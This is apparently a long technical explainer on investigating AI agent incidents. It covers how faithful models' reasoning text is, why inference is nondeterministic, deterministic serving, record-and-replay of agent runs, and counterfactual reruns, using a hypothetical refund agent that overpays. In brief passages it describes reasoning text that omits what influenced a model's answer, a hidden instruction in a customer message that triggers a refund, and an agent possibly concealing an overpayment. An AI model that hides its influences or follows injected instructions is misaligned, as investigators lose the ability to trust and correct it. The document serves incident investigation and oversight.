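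Language models that read transcripts for investigators don't reliably distinguish evidence that rests only on the agent's own words from evidence with other support. Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote their evidence about each run and label which quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of such quotations by 18 to 55 percentage points. A company that uses a language model to search long transcripts should therefore have a program or a person determine who wrote each passage the model quotes.

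*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning text discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

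At a rate of 25%, silence means little. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden instruction influenced the refund, and finds no mention of one in the reasoning text. If the text would never mention an instruction that had no influence, the probability falls only to:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

METR ran a similar experiment later in 2025 with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The hints appeared in the reasoning text in nearly every case. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything about it but may need to write out a long calculation to complete it. Reading "4500" as euros takes no working, so the refund agent's reasoning text could easily omit it. A plan to conceal the overpayment over several steps would be more likely to leave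 a trace in the text.

The models used in both experiments have since been replaced, so their percentages should not be applied to an agent running in late 2026. Researchers were still cautious about reasoning text in 2026. Gruber and Hilgert doubted that it was complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because it varies between providers and raises privacy concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

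Leaving the agent's reasoning out makes sense for a record meant to settle disputes between companies, but an investigator would lose a good source of hypotheses. The most useful passages are the ones somebody can check. If the refund agent had written "this supplier lists prices in cents" before it requested 4500, the shop could confirm the statement with the supplier. The shop would then have to explain why the request contradicted the reasoning, and adding a unit to the tool result might not be the right fix.

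The shop can also adapt the 2025 design to its own agent. It would submit the same order many times, with "4500" as the lookup result in half the runs and "4500 cents" in the other half, and compare the amounts the agent requests. A difference would show that the missing unit affects the amount, whatever the reasoning text contains.

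## Why does the same request give a different answer when it is run again?

A week after the incident, suppose the shop sends the customer's message to its refund agent again, using a test account. It has changed nothing, yet the agent now requests a refund of €45. The difference could have come from four places:

- Software picks each token at random from the model's probability distribution.
- The distribution itself can come out slightly differently for the same input, because of rounding.
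- The provider may have changed the model, its settings or the software around it without telling the shop.
- The outside world may have changed. If the supplier has switched to euros, `get_order` now returns "45".

If the shop's harness saved the exact input to every model call, the shop can tell whether outside conditions changed by comparing the two runs call by call and finding the first input that differs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) points out that retries and routing decisions can also change how many times a step runs. For example, if a lookup fails and the harness tries again, the context may contain an extra error message. If two calls received the same input, byte for byte, but produced different outputs, the cause is chance, rounding or something on the provider's side.

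### Temperature zero and seeds

Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits *z* into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the only plausible tokens are "4500" and "45", with logits of 12 and 10. The probability of "4500" is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which removes the random choice.

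Setting a seed makes the random choice repeatable at temperatures above zero. The seed is the starting value for the random number generator, so the same seed always gives the same series of numbers. For example, if the generator produces a number between 0 and 1 and the software picks "4500" whenever that number is below 0.88, the same seed leads to the same pick.

Neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed controls the logits. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the logits can change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. With a seed, it can do so when the random number falls close to a boundary between tokens. If rounding moves each boundary by 0.0001, the choice changes on average once in 10,000 tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens has roughly a 10% chance of changing somewhere.

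### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point formats, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 1 to −10²⁰ gives −10²⁰ again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

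(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

Language models usually use much shorter numbers. BF16, a common format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, while adding them in pairs, as (256 + 1) + (1 + 1), gives 258. The correct answer is 259. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

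Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, contains a more extreme case. He took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled and summed them 10,000 times, and got 102 different results, all very close to zero. A model computes every logit through a long series of sums, many over thousands of numbers.

### How other customers' requests change the sums

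Many engineers blamed the variation on parallel hardware, but Horace He rejected this explanation for language models. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, and if each core adds its share to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. When he ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, rarely let cores add their results in a varying order when the model is producing text.

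The order changes because servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size of the batch. With 200 requests and 100 cores, each core can do all the additions for two requests. With a single request, that approach would leave 99 cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines their partial sums. In the example above, one core would get 256, while two cores sharing the sum would get 258.

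A server that received the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers every time. But a customer controls only their own request, and the size of the batch it joins depends on how busy the server is, which looks random to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that answers also vary in this way on processors other than GPUs.

The other customers' requests were therefore an input to the run, and no deployer's log contains them. Even if the shop has stored every byte it sent and received, an investigator cannot determine from those records alone what the model would compute.

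Factors other than the batch can also change how the sums are grouped. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server reads the tokens of a prompt together but writes new tokens one at a time, and may group the additions differently in each case. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. This affects anyone who restores a run to a chosen step. After a restore to step 40, for example, the model reads the first 40 steps as part of a prompt instead of writing them itself, so the logits may differ slightly even on a machine with no other users.

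### One prompt, 1,000 runs

To see how much the rounding matters, Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have had almost equal logits, so that a small rounding error could change which was higher. Once the model has written a different word, that word becomes part of the input for everything after it, so the rest of the text can differ too. The eight "New York City" runs can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so at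 least 72 came from runs that wrote "Queens, New York" and diverged later.

Repeated runs of an agent can diverge more than repeated runs of a prompt for a biography, because a different word in a tool call can bring back a different result. So it matters how often rounding changes a decision and not only the wording. Xin and colleagues measured this on 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero. They used SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, with its standard settings, and changed only how many problems they sent at once.

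| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

The Qwen model got between 1,236 and 1,240 problems right at every load, although 33 individual answers changed. The chance of such a change grows with the length of a run. If each of an agent's decisions independently had a 2.5% chance of changing with load, a run of 40 decisions would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of containing at least one change.

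### Making the sums independent of the batch

He's remedy was to write kernels that add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Only three kinds of operation in a typical model involve such sums. He could fix two of them, normalisation and matrix multiplication, by dividing the work in the same way for every batch size. This reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%.

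The third, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens, which is too slow in a long context unless several cores share the work. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. He fixed the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. He measured the slowdown on a smaller model generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 after he improved the attention kernel. He had not put much effort into making the kernels fast.

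### Deterministic serving in 2026

Two open-source programs that companies use to run models on their own servers soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang in the same month. The other program, vLLM, has a batch-invariant mode, which its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels a beta in autumn 2026. The mode at first required an Nvidia H100 or newer, but it now runs on Nvidia GPUs going back to the A100 (2020) and on some AMD and Intel chips. The documentation lists the models that the developers have tested, and its examples combine the mode with a seed at a temperature of 0.7.

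Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, argue that these modes lacked a precise definition of what they guarantee, and propose one. They call a system deterministic if two requests with the same model, set-up, prompt and starting state of the random number generator produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position both runs reach. They then tested the two programs by changing the batch, how the server divides up the prompt, whether the model writes a text or reads it back, and whether the server reuses stored results.

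For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed them all with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing a text and reading it back, which is the case that matters for restoring a run. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs failed some comparisons of every type. Qin and colleagues say these failures are not necessarily bugs, since the developers may not have intended to cover such cases. A mismatch in the last bit usually leaves the text unchanged, but an investigator should still test one of these modes with the model and kernel in question before relying on it.

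Whether a seeded request gives the same answer again can also depend on other users' settings. Xin and colleagues found that, in SGLang's deterministic mode, a seeded request could give different results if another request in the same batch used temperature zero or a different sampling method. The results were the same when all the requests sampled in the same way.

Qin and colleagues built a system, Vosti, and proved mathematically that it meets their definition. The proof relies on assumptions about some components they did not verify. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from servers switching between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones the server uses.

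| System | Speed compared with standard settings | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token | Mismatches with Gemma 3 4B |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token | Mismatches with Gemma 3 4B, and with one attention kernel on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Detent | About 1.1 times the time per token | Outputs match only on one set-up, with the same fixed settings |
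| Vosti | Slower than standard vLLM and SGLang, but 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode at writing tokens | One GPU only, and no guarantee across chips, compilers or number formats |

The figures for the first three systems come from Detent's developers, who ran two large models on four H100 GPUs. The highest figures overstate the usual slowdown because they come from tests where requests arrived faster than the slower modes could process them. In two tests without this backlog, the existing modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent.

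*CoRun* (2026) takes a simpler approach and pads every batch to a fixed size, so that ordinary kernels always divide the work in the same way. It reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. None of these systems improves the model's answers, and Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would meet their definition.

A deterministic mode can reliably reproduce the original run only if it was already on when the incident happened. If the shop had served its own model with standard settings on the day of the refund, deterministic reruns would all give the same answer, but that answer might be €45 instead of the original amount.

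A deterministic mode can also make a test look stronger than it is. If the shop repeats one request 100 times in this mode with the same seed, it gets the same result every time, which counts as only one observation. To find out how often the agent overpays, the shop has to vary the seed.

### What hosted models offer

Most deployers don't run the model themselves, so they depend on what the provider's interface allows. OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in November 2023. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and described the system fingerprint, a short code that the server returns with each response to identify the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings. OpenAI expected to change its numerical configuration a few times a year, and warned that responses could occasionally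 differ even if the seed, the fingerprint and all other settings matched.

OpenAI has since archived that guide and marked it as possibly outdated. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older Chat Completions interface and does not offer one in the newer Responses interface. In December 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, still described the seed as a preview feature and did not guarantee repeatable results.

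If the provider supplies a fingerprint, it is still worth storing with each model call. If the fingerprint differs between the incident and the rerun, the shop knows something changed on the provider's side. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that the conditions were the same, because it does not describe the other requests in the batch.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, and gives every updated model a new identifier. Some older models also have short aliases, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which point to the latest dated version. A shop that stored only the alias may not be able to tell which version it used.

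But the same weights can behave differently when the system around them changes. Anthropic lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the parts that may change while the model identifier stays the same. It tells customers that such an update is the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. The three faults of August 2025 were all in this serving layer. A customer who received Thai characters in an English answer and repeated the request in October would have reached repaired servers and probably concluded that the first answer was a fluke.

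Some deployers cannot set the temperature to zero. The *anthropic_utils* code from Griptape, a company that makes software for building agents, treats the temperature setting as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 onwards. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) warns that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

Providers could in principle run a deterministic mode for customers who want one, but it might slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server was processing ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that had to be deterministic. The whole batch switched to the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. The paper proposes a way to check and correct only the requests that must be deterministic, and suggests that the slowdown may be why companies have used deterministic inference mainly for debugging.

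Even a provider with such a mode would have to keep the weights, the old server software and compatible hardware for as long as investigators might need them. Anthropic sets a retirement date for every model identifier. After that date, a deployer can't rerun the model even approximately.

Exact reruns are more realistic for a deployer that hosts an open-weight model itself. Shah found that a local model repeated its outputs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. A deployer that uses a model hosted by a provider can still record every output the first time and use the recording in place of the model in a rerun.

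## How does deterministic replay work, and what does it prove?

In deterministic replay, a recorder saves everything that crosses the boundaries, which are the points where the harness receives something it cannot compute itself. These inputs include model outputs, tool results, the time and random numbers. Engineers later run the harness again with the saved inputs. This works because the harness is ordinary software, which takes the same steps whenever it receives the same inputs in the same order. The model might answer differently if called again, but the replay uses its saved answer, so engineers can repeat the run as often as they like.

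*NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, points out that "replay" often means giving recorded inputs to a live model, whose outputs may then differ from the originals. That is a rerun, because in a deterministic replay the harness contacts neither the model nor the outside world.

### Replay before AI agents

Engineers developed deterministic replay for other kinds of software. In 2002, researchers presented ReVirt, a system for investigating break-ins. It ran a whole operating system inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and kept its log outside, where an intruder could not easily reach it. The log contained all data from the network, keyboard and clock, and the exact instruction at which each interruption occurred. This was enough to repeat the machine's work instruction by instruction, and logging slowed the machine by at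 most 8%. To test ReVirt, the researchers restored an old Linux bug that an attacker could exploit only when the timing was right, and used it to break in. They then replayed the attack, stopping to examine the machine.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. It records what the operating system returns to a group of programs. During replay, rr gives the programs these recorded results instead of opening files or contacting other machines. Recording took less than twice as long as a normal run on four of five test workloads, but 7.85 times as long on the fifth, which ran many processes in parallel.

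Replay can reveal information that nobody logged. *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a method for checking concurrent programs, describes pausing an rr replay at a chosen instruction and examining values missing from the original trace.

Most replay tools for agents place their boundaries at calls to models and tools, so they record far less. One of ReVirt's tests involved 15 million calls to the operating system, while the refund agent makes five calls in a run. One of these agent tools, agentrr, is an early release that its developers describe as rr for AI agents.

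### The record and replay procedures

The procedures below simplify those that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, use for groups of agents that work together.

```
RECORD
save the task, starting state, harness version and settings
n = 0
each time the harness sends a request q across a boundary:
    n = n + 1
    save (n, q)
    r = live response from the model, tool, clock or other source
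    save (n, r)
    give r to the harness

REPLAY
restore the task, starting state, harness version and settings
n = 0
each time the harness sends a request q across a boundary:
    n = n + 1
    if the recording has no request n:
        stop and report an extra request
    if normalise(q) differs from normalise(recorded request n):
        stop and report a divergence at n
    give recorded response n to the harness
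when the harness finishes:
    if the recording contains further requests, report them as missing
```

The recorder saves each request before it waits for the response. If the recorder writes to disk at once and the harness crashes halfway through a payment, the recording still contains the payment request. The function `normalise` removes irrelevant differences between requests, such as the order of fields or a random identifier that changes every time.

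The replay stops at a mismatch rather than searching the recording for another entry that fits. O'Callahan and colleagues found that a small error in a replay may cause no visible difference until long afterwards, which makes it very hard to trace, so they made rr check its consistency often. If an agent replay continued after a mismatch, it would give the harness a response recorded for a different request, and the later steps would be meaningless.

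### How to match a request to its recorded response

Luan and colleagues require a request to match in both position and content. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes agents built around an event log, with a simpler rule that uses only content. The system stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the messages, model identifier and tool definitions. For tools, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

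When an agent sends the same request more than once, the request's content alone doesn't determine which recorded response to return. For example, an agent might check a job's status five times and receive "running" four times and then "finished". The tool documented in Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, which records model calls, keeps a queue of responses for each distinct request and returns them in the order they originally arrived. If the program makes a request more times during replay than it did in the recording, the replay has diverged.

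Matching responses to tool calls by position can be too strict when developers test a changed agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, gives the example of a new prompt that causes an agent to look up a policy before a submission instead of after it. Either order is fine, but a replay that matched purely by position would return the wrong data. The method therefore matches tool calls on their arguments and the simulated state of the session, regardless of order.

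An investigator should usually prefer the strict rule. The harness has not changed since the incident, so if it sends its requests in a different order, some input that affected the order is probably missing from the recording.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a protocol for comparing repeated runs, adds that experimenters need an explicit rule for requests that match nothing in the recording. The replay could stop, return an error or pass the request to a simulated service. It could also pass the request to the real service, but then a replay of the refund might pay the customer again.

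### The refund, replayed

The refund run has five crossings:

| n | Request from the harness | Response from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To the model: instructions, tool definitions, the customer's message | A request for `get_order` |
| 2 | To `get_order`: the order number | "4500" |
| 3 | To the model: all of the above and "4500" | A request for `issue_refund` with 4500 |
| 4 | To `issue_refund`: 4500 | A success code |
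| 5 | To the model: all of the above and the success code | A message that the refund is on its way |

During replay, the harness recomputes the middle column, and only the right-hand column comes from the recording. At the fourth crossing, the harness requests a payment of €4,500. The replay software intercepts the request, confirms that it matches the recorded one and returns the recorded success code, so no money moves.

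Here a replay adds little to a complete transcript, because the harness passed on every figure unchanged. A replay would be more useful if a bug in the harness had turned "45.00" into "4500". The recording would contain "45.00" at the second crossing and "4500" in the prompt at the third. An engineer could replay the run in a debugger, pause it between the two crossings and find the line of code that removed the decimal point.

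Now suppose the shop fixes this bug and replays the same run. The third prompt now contains "45.00", which differs from the recorded prompt, so the replay stops. The recording contains no response to the new prompt. The shop has to call the model to find out what it would do with the correct figure.

### Four conditions for a faithful replay

Luan and colleagues' guarantee that a replay reconstructs the original steps depends on four conditions:

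1. The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same as in the original run.
2. The program behaves deterministically between boundaries: from the same state, with the same input and the same response, it always takes the same next step.
3. The recording contains every model response, tool result and other outside input that affected the program's state, and every decision about which of several parallel tasks ran next.
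4. The replay returns a recorded response only after it has checked the position and content of the request, and it separately checks a hash of each step that it reconstructs.

Nothing in this list requires the model or any outside service to be deterministic. The replay also doesn't have to reproduce the original timing or memory layout.

Programmers can violate the second condition without noticing. If a Python harness keeps its tool names in a set, their order can change each time the program starts. When the harness lists the tools in the prompt in that order, a change stops the replay at the first model call. This is annoying but harmless, since the mismatch points to the problem.

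The third condition is the hardest to verify. If the harness puts the time of day into its prompt and the recorder did not save the clock reading, the prompt will differ and the replay will stop. But if the harness also reads the shop's refund policy from a file that the recorder ignores, every replay will match until someone edits the file. The edit will reveal the gap, but by then the old policy may no longer exist.

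### Recording at the network: agrepl

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that uses a proxy between an agent and the network to record every web request and response. The user starts a recording with a command such as `agrepl record -- python agent.py`. To replay it, agrepl runs the original command again, answers its requests from the recording and blocks all outgoing traffic. According to its documentation, agrepl works with any command-line program without changes to the program's code.

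Mudasiru ran 250 replays across five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score. The median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run, which would cut a 1.4-second model call to about 0.02 seconds. This makes it practical to replay a long run many times while looking for a fault.

The 250 replays are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they covered only five workloads and deterministic replays of one recording all give the same result. A network proxy also can't capture inputs that never cross the network, such as the computer's clock, random numbers and local files.

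Web requests contain many details that change for unimportant reasons, so Mudasiru's software sorts differences in message headers into signal and noise. The project's roadmap also includes AI-assisted fuzzy matching of requests. Developers might welcome this because small changes would no longer interrupt a test. It would be risky in an investigation, however, because the harness might receive the response to a request that was only similar to its own.

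### Running new code inside an old incident: Chronicle

After the incident, the shop might add a cap to `issue_refund` and want to check whether the cap would have prevented the payment. A full replay can't test this, because it never runs the tool. Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, offers what they call cut-point replay, in which engineers choose some boundaries where new code runs live and Chronicle uses recorded responses at the others. The shop would take the first two model responses and the lookup result from the recording, then run the new `issue_refund` live against a test account. The tool would receive the same 4500 as in the incident.

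Programmers mark each boundary in the agent's code with a one-line annotation. Chronicle numbers the calls to each boundary separately, so the third model call in a replay gets the third recorded model response. If the program calls a recorded boundary more or fewer times than in the original run, the replay fails. This check only counts calls, so it misses changes in their order or in the content of requests. If the cap refused the refund but the shop still took the last model response from the recording, the replayed agent would tell the customer that the refund was on its way. The last model call should therefore run live too.

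Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents that they wrote themselves, each with a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one, an agent confused an order number with the amount to refund. In another, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the customer had asked to sell $1,000 worth. For all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed with a repaired one, as it should. A comparison method that took every response from the recording ran neither tool, so the test failed with both.

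They also made 192 copies of the repaired tools, each with one small deliberate error, and checked how many the tests could distinguish from the correct versions. The tests caught 51, while the comparison method caught none. Of the 141 the tests missed, 110 behaved identically to the correct tool on the recorded input. The other 31 changed only details such as a status label, and none allowed the harmful action. A test built from a single incident covers only that incident's inputs. For example, a €4,000 cap would stop the €4,500 refund but would still let the agent pay €3,000 on a €30 order.

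Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to the time a model call takes. Chawla and Koul also replayed the six recordings 20 times without divergence. However, their simulated models always gave the same answers, so the test checks the replay software but doesn't show how it performs on runs recorded from a real model. Their incidents had no loops, retries or groups of agents, which often cause trouble in real runs.

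### When does a replay count as a match?

A replay can match the original run in one respect and differ in another, so Shah reports the share of an agent's actions that match instead of declaring a run reproducible. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) measures how much the result depends on what is compared.

The researchers used AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to control simulated apps for things like email, music and payments. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147. For each one, they executed the agent's recorded code again, so the model's part came from the recording, but ran the simulated apps afresh to test whether an environment can be restored well enough for its responses to match the recorded ones.

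Liu and Lu restored the environment in two ways. One used the archive's declared settings, including a fixed seed for random numbers. The other also reset the random number generator before every step. They replayed each run twice with each method, for 284 attempts, and counted a run only if both attempts matched.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
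| Printed output, changes to the databases, and the test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Changes to the databases and the test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| The test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Taken alone, the first row overstates how often the declared settings fail to restore a run. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed this strict comparison, the difference was in text about when a login token would expire. In 24 of those 25, the databases and verdict still matched at the end, and the other run did not finish within the time limit.

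The other four runs printed the same text as the originals and received the same verdict, but left different data in the simulated phone app. Two runs can both receive a verdict of "failed" because the agent failed the same tests, even if the data differs.

Two copies that matched on all three criteria could still behave differently afterwards. One run contained 20 logins and passed every check under both methods. Liu and Lu restored it both ways, then added a command requesting a password reset. The two copies returned the same response but stored different reset codes, because their random number generators were at different points in their sequences. The difference disappeared when they set the generators to the same point.

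Login tokens caused a more consequential difference in the same run. Under the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens, but resetting the generator made them all identical. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. This worked when the tokens were different, but when they were identical, logging out had also cancelled the first one, so the app rejected the requests. The databases didn't show this difference because the app kept its list of cancelled tokens elsewhere.

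What to compare therefore depends on the purpose of the replay. An investigator who wants to know which records an agent changed can ignore the expiry text, but someone who wants a live model to continue from the restored point can't, because the model will read it and might react. They also need to restore hidden state, such as the state of the random number generator.

The study covers one old version of AppWorld and runs by one model from 2024. Liu and Lu do not claim that hidden differences are common, and they found none in a smaller check of 12 runs in another test environment.

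### What can go wrong in practice

The worst outcome is a replay that repeats a real action. Chronicle answers from its recording only the calls that a programmer has marked as boundaries, and Chawla and Koul warn that an unmarked call runs live. If the shop had forgotten to mark `issue_refund`, 20 replays would cost it €90,000. It would be safer to block all network traffic, as agrepl does, and to remove any working credentials from the machine. For cut-point replay, where a tool is supposed to run live, Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated copy in which the tool can do no damage.

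The opposite problem arises when a run continues live after a replayed section. Luan and colleagues point out that a recorded success message does not recreate what the original action produced. Suppose an agent saved a document to an online service at step 3, and a live model takes over from the replay at step 10. The replay never sent the save request to the service, so the document won't be there if the model tries to open it. Engineers have to restore the service from a backup, or reset it and safely repeat the action in a test environment.

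In a full replay, no outside service can reject expired credentials. But the harness may compare a token's expiry date with the current time and request a new token if the old one has expired. The original run contained no such request, so the replay stops. The recorder can prevent this by also saving clock readings. For a live continuation, engineers need new credentials, and the new tokens will differ from those in the recorded text.

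A replay can differ from the original run if the harness reads shared state without recording what it read. For example, if the harness reads the agent's notes from an ordinary file, and an employee has corrected a note since the incident, the replay will load the corrected version and the prompt will differ from the recorded one. O'Callahan and colleagues faced a similar problem with rr, which works only if the recorded programs do not share memory with programs outside the recording.

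Concurrency is harder to handle. Suppose a harness sends two lookups at once and adds the results to the prompt in the order they arrive. In the original run, the price came before the customer's address. In the replay, the harness's threads might process them in the opposite order, which changes the prompt. Luan and colleagues record the original order and use it to detect such a change, but they don't force the program to follow that order. Chronicle does not support parallel tool calls. rr avoids the problem by running one thread at a time and recording when it switches between them, which is one reason it was so slow on the parallel workload.

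The shop could also record its harness with rr, which would capture clock readings, random numbers and file contents without anyone marking them as boundaries. But rr repeats the original program down to the contents of its memory, so the shop could not use that recording to test a new version of the harness.

### What a successful replay proves

If every request in a replay matches, the shop knows that this version of the harness takes these steps when given these responses. It can conclude that the harness paid €4,500 because the model requested 4500, not because of a fault between the request and the payment. The match also suggests that the recording includes the inputs that affected those steps, except any that happened to be the same both times.

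A replay can expose some tampering. If an employee had changed the model's recorded request from 4500 to 45, the replayed harness would request a payment of €45, which would not match the recorded payment request of 4500. The replay would not reveal the change if the employee had changed every copy of the figure to 45.

But a replay does not show why the model requested 4500, because it uses the model's recorded response instead of running the model again. That response would replay the same way whether the model had taken "4500" for euros, followed a hidden instruction or picked an unlikely token by chance. For the same reason, even a thousand successful replays would not show how often the model makes this request.

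Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs by groups of agents on web tasks. Three times for each run, they replayed the steps before the failure and then let the live model and tools continue. The replayed steps always matched the originals, but what happened next still varied, and the same failure recurred in only 81% of attempts. When they repeated the whole task from the beginning, it recurred in 68%. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and the researchers found five clear mistakes in an audit of 72 of its judgments.

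Both the model and the outside world contributed to the variation. On one task, three attempts started from identical replayed steps, made no further tool calls, and ended in three different unsupported answers. On another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the later one because it had received too many requests.

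## How can investigators tell which step caused the outcome?

Investigators can't tell from a full replay why the model requested €4,500. To find out, they have to change something in the run, let the live model continue and see whether the outcome changes.

### Why the last wrong step may not be the cause

The last wrong step before the shop lost its money was the request to `issue_refund` for 4500. An investigator who stopped there might conclude that the model makes mistakes with payments, and never examine the lookup result. Shah, who developed the failure-tracing tool Causal Agent Replay, gives the example of a support agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction. The agent has already decided on the refund before it calls the refund tool, so Shah considers it a category error to blame the call. Huo and colleagues note that in a long run, a wrong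 decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

A more useful definition of a cause is a step that, when changed, alters how often the outcome occurs. Frequency matters because model outputs vary, and a single rerun might go right by luck. Both tool results and model decisions can be causes, and a run can have several. In the shop's case, the payment request is a cause because replacing 4500 with 45 would have prevented the loss, but this doesn't explain why the model requested 4500.

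### The counterfactual rerun

A counterfactual rerun tests whether a particular step was a cause:

1. Restore the run to the point just before the chosen step, including the model's context and the state of the tools.
2. Change one item, such as a tool result, an instruction or an action by the model.
3. Let the live model continue to the end in a test environment, and note the outcome. Repeat this many times.
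4. Restore the run to the same point and let it continue just as many times without the change.
5. Compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the change.

Investigators need the unchanged runs, even though they already know how the original run ended, because an agent that failed once may succeed from the same step without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failures by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where the tasks included refunds and product recalls. They restored each run to a random step, repeated the agent's own action there and let the agent continue. The agent completed the task in 27.7% of these continuations.

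Investigators can test a step's effect with a very small change. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests search agents by deleting one document from a list of ten results and continuing the run from there. It attributes any later difference to the missing document alone, which is safe only if the agent would otherwise have behaved exactly as before. If the model's outputs vary, only repeated runs can separate the document's effect from chance.

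### The refund, rerun 40 times

Suppose the shop restores its run to the moment after the lookup. It lets the model continue 20 times with the original result, "4500", and 20 times with "45.00 EUR". These counts are invented:

| Lookup result | Wrong refunds | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4500" | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| "45.00 EUR" | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

The intervals use Wilson's method because the simplest textbook formula would give 0 of 20 an interval of zero width. The difference is 85 percentage points, with an interval of about 58 to 95. If the change had no effect, the chance of all 17 wrong refunds falling in the first group would be about one in 78 million.

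The shop can conclude that the lookup result caused the wrong refund and estimate how often the error would recur in the same situation. But it can't yet attribute the error to the missing unit, because "45.00 EUR" differs from "4500" in both the number and the unit. A third group of runs with "4500 cents" would test the unit by itself.

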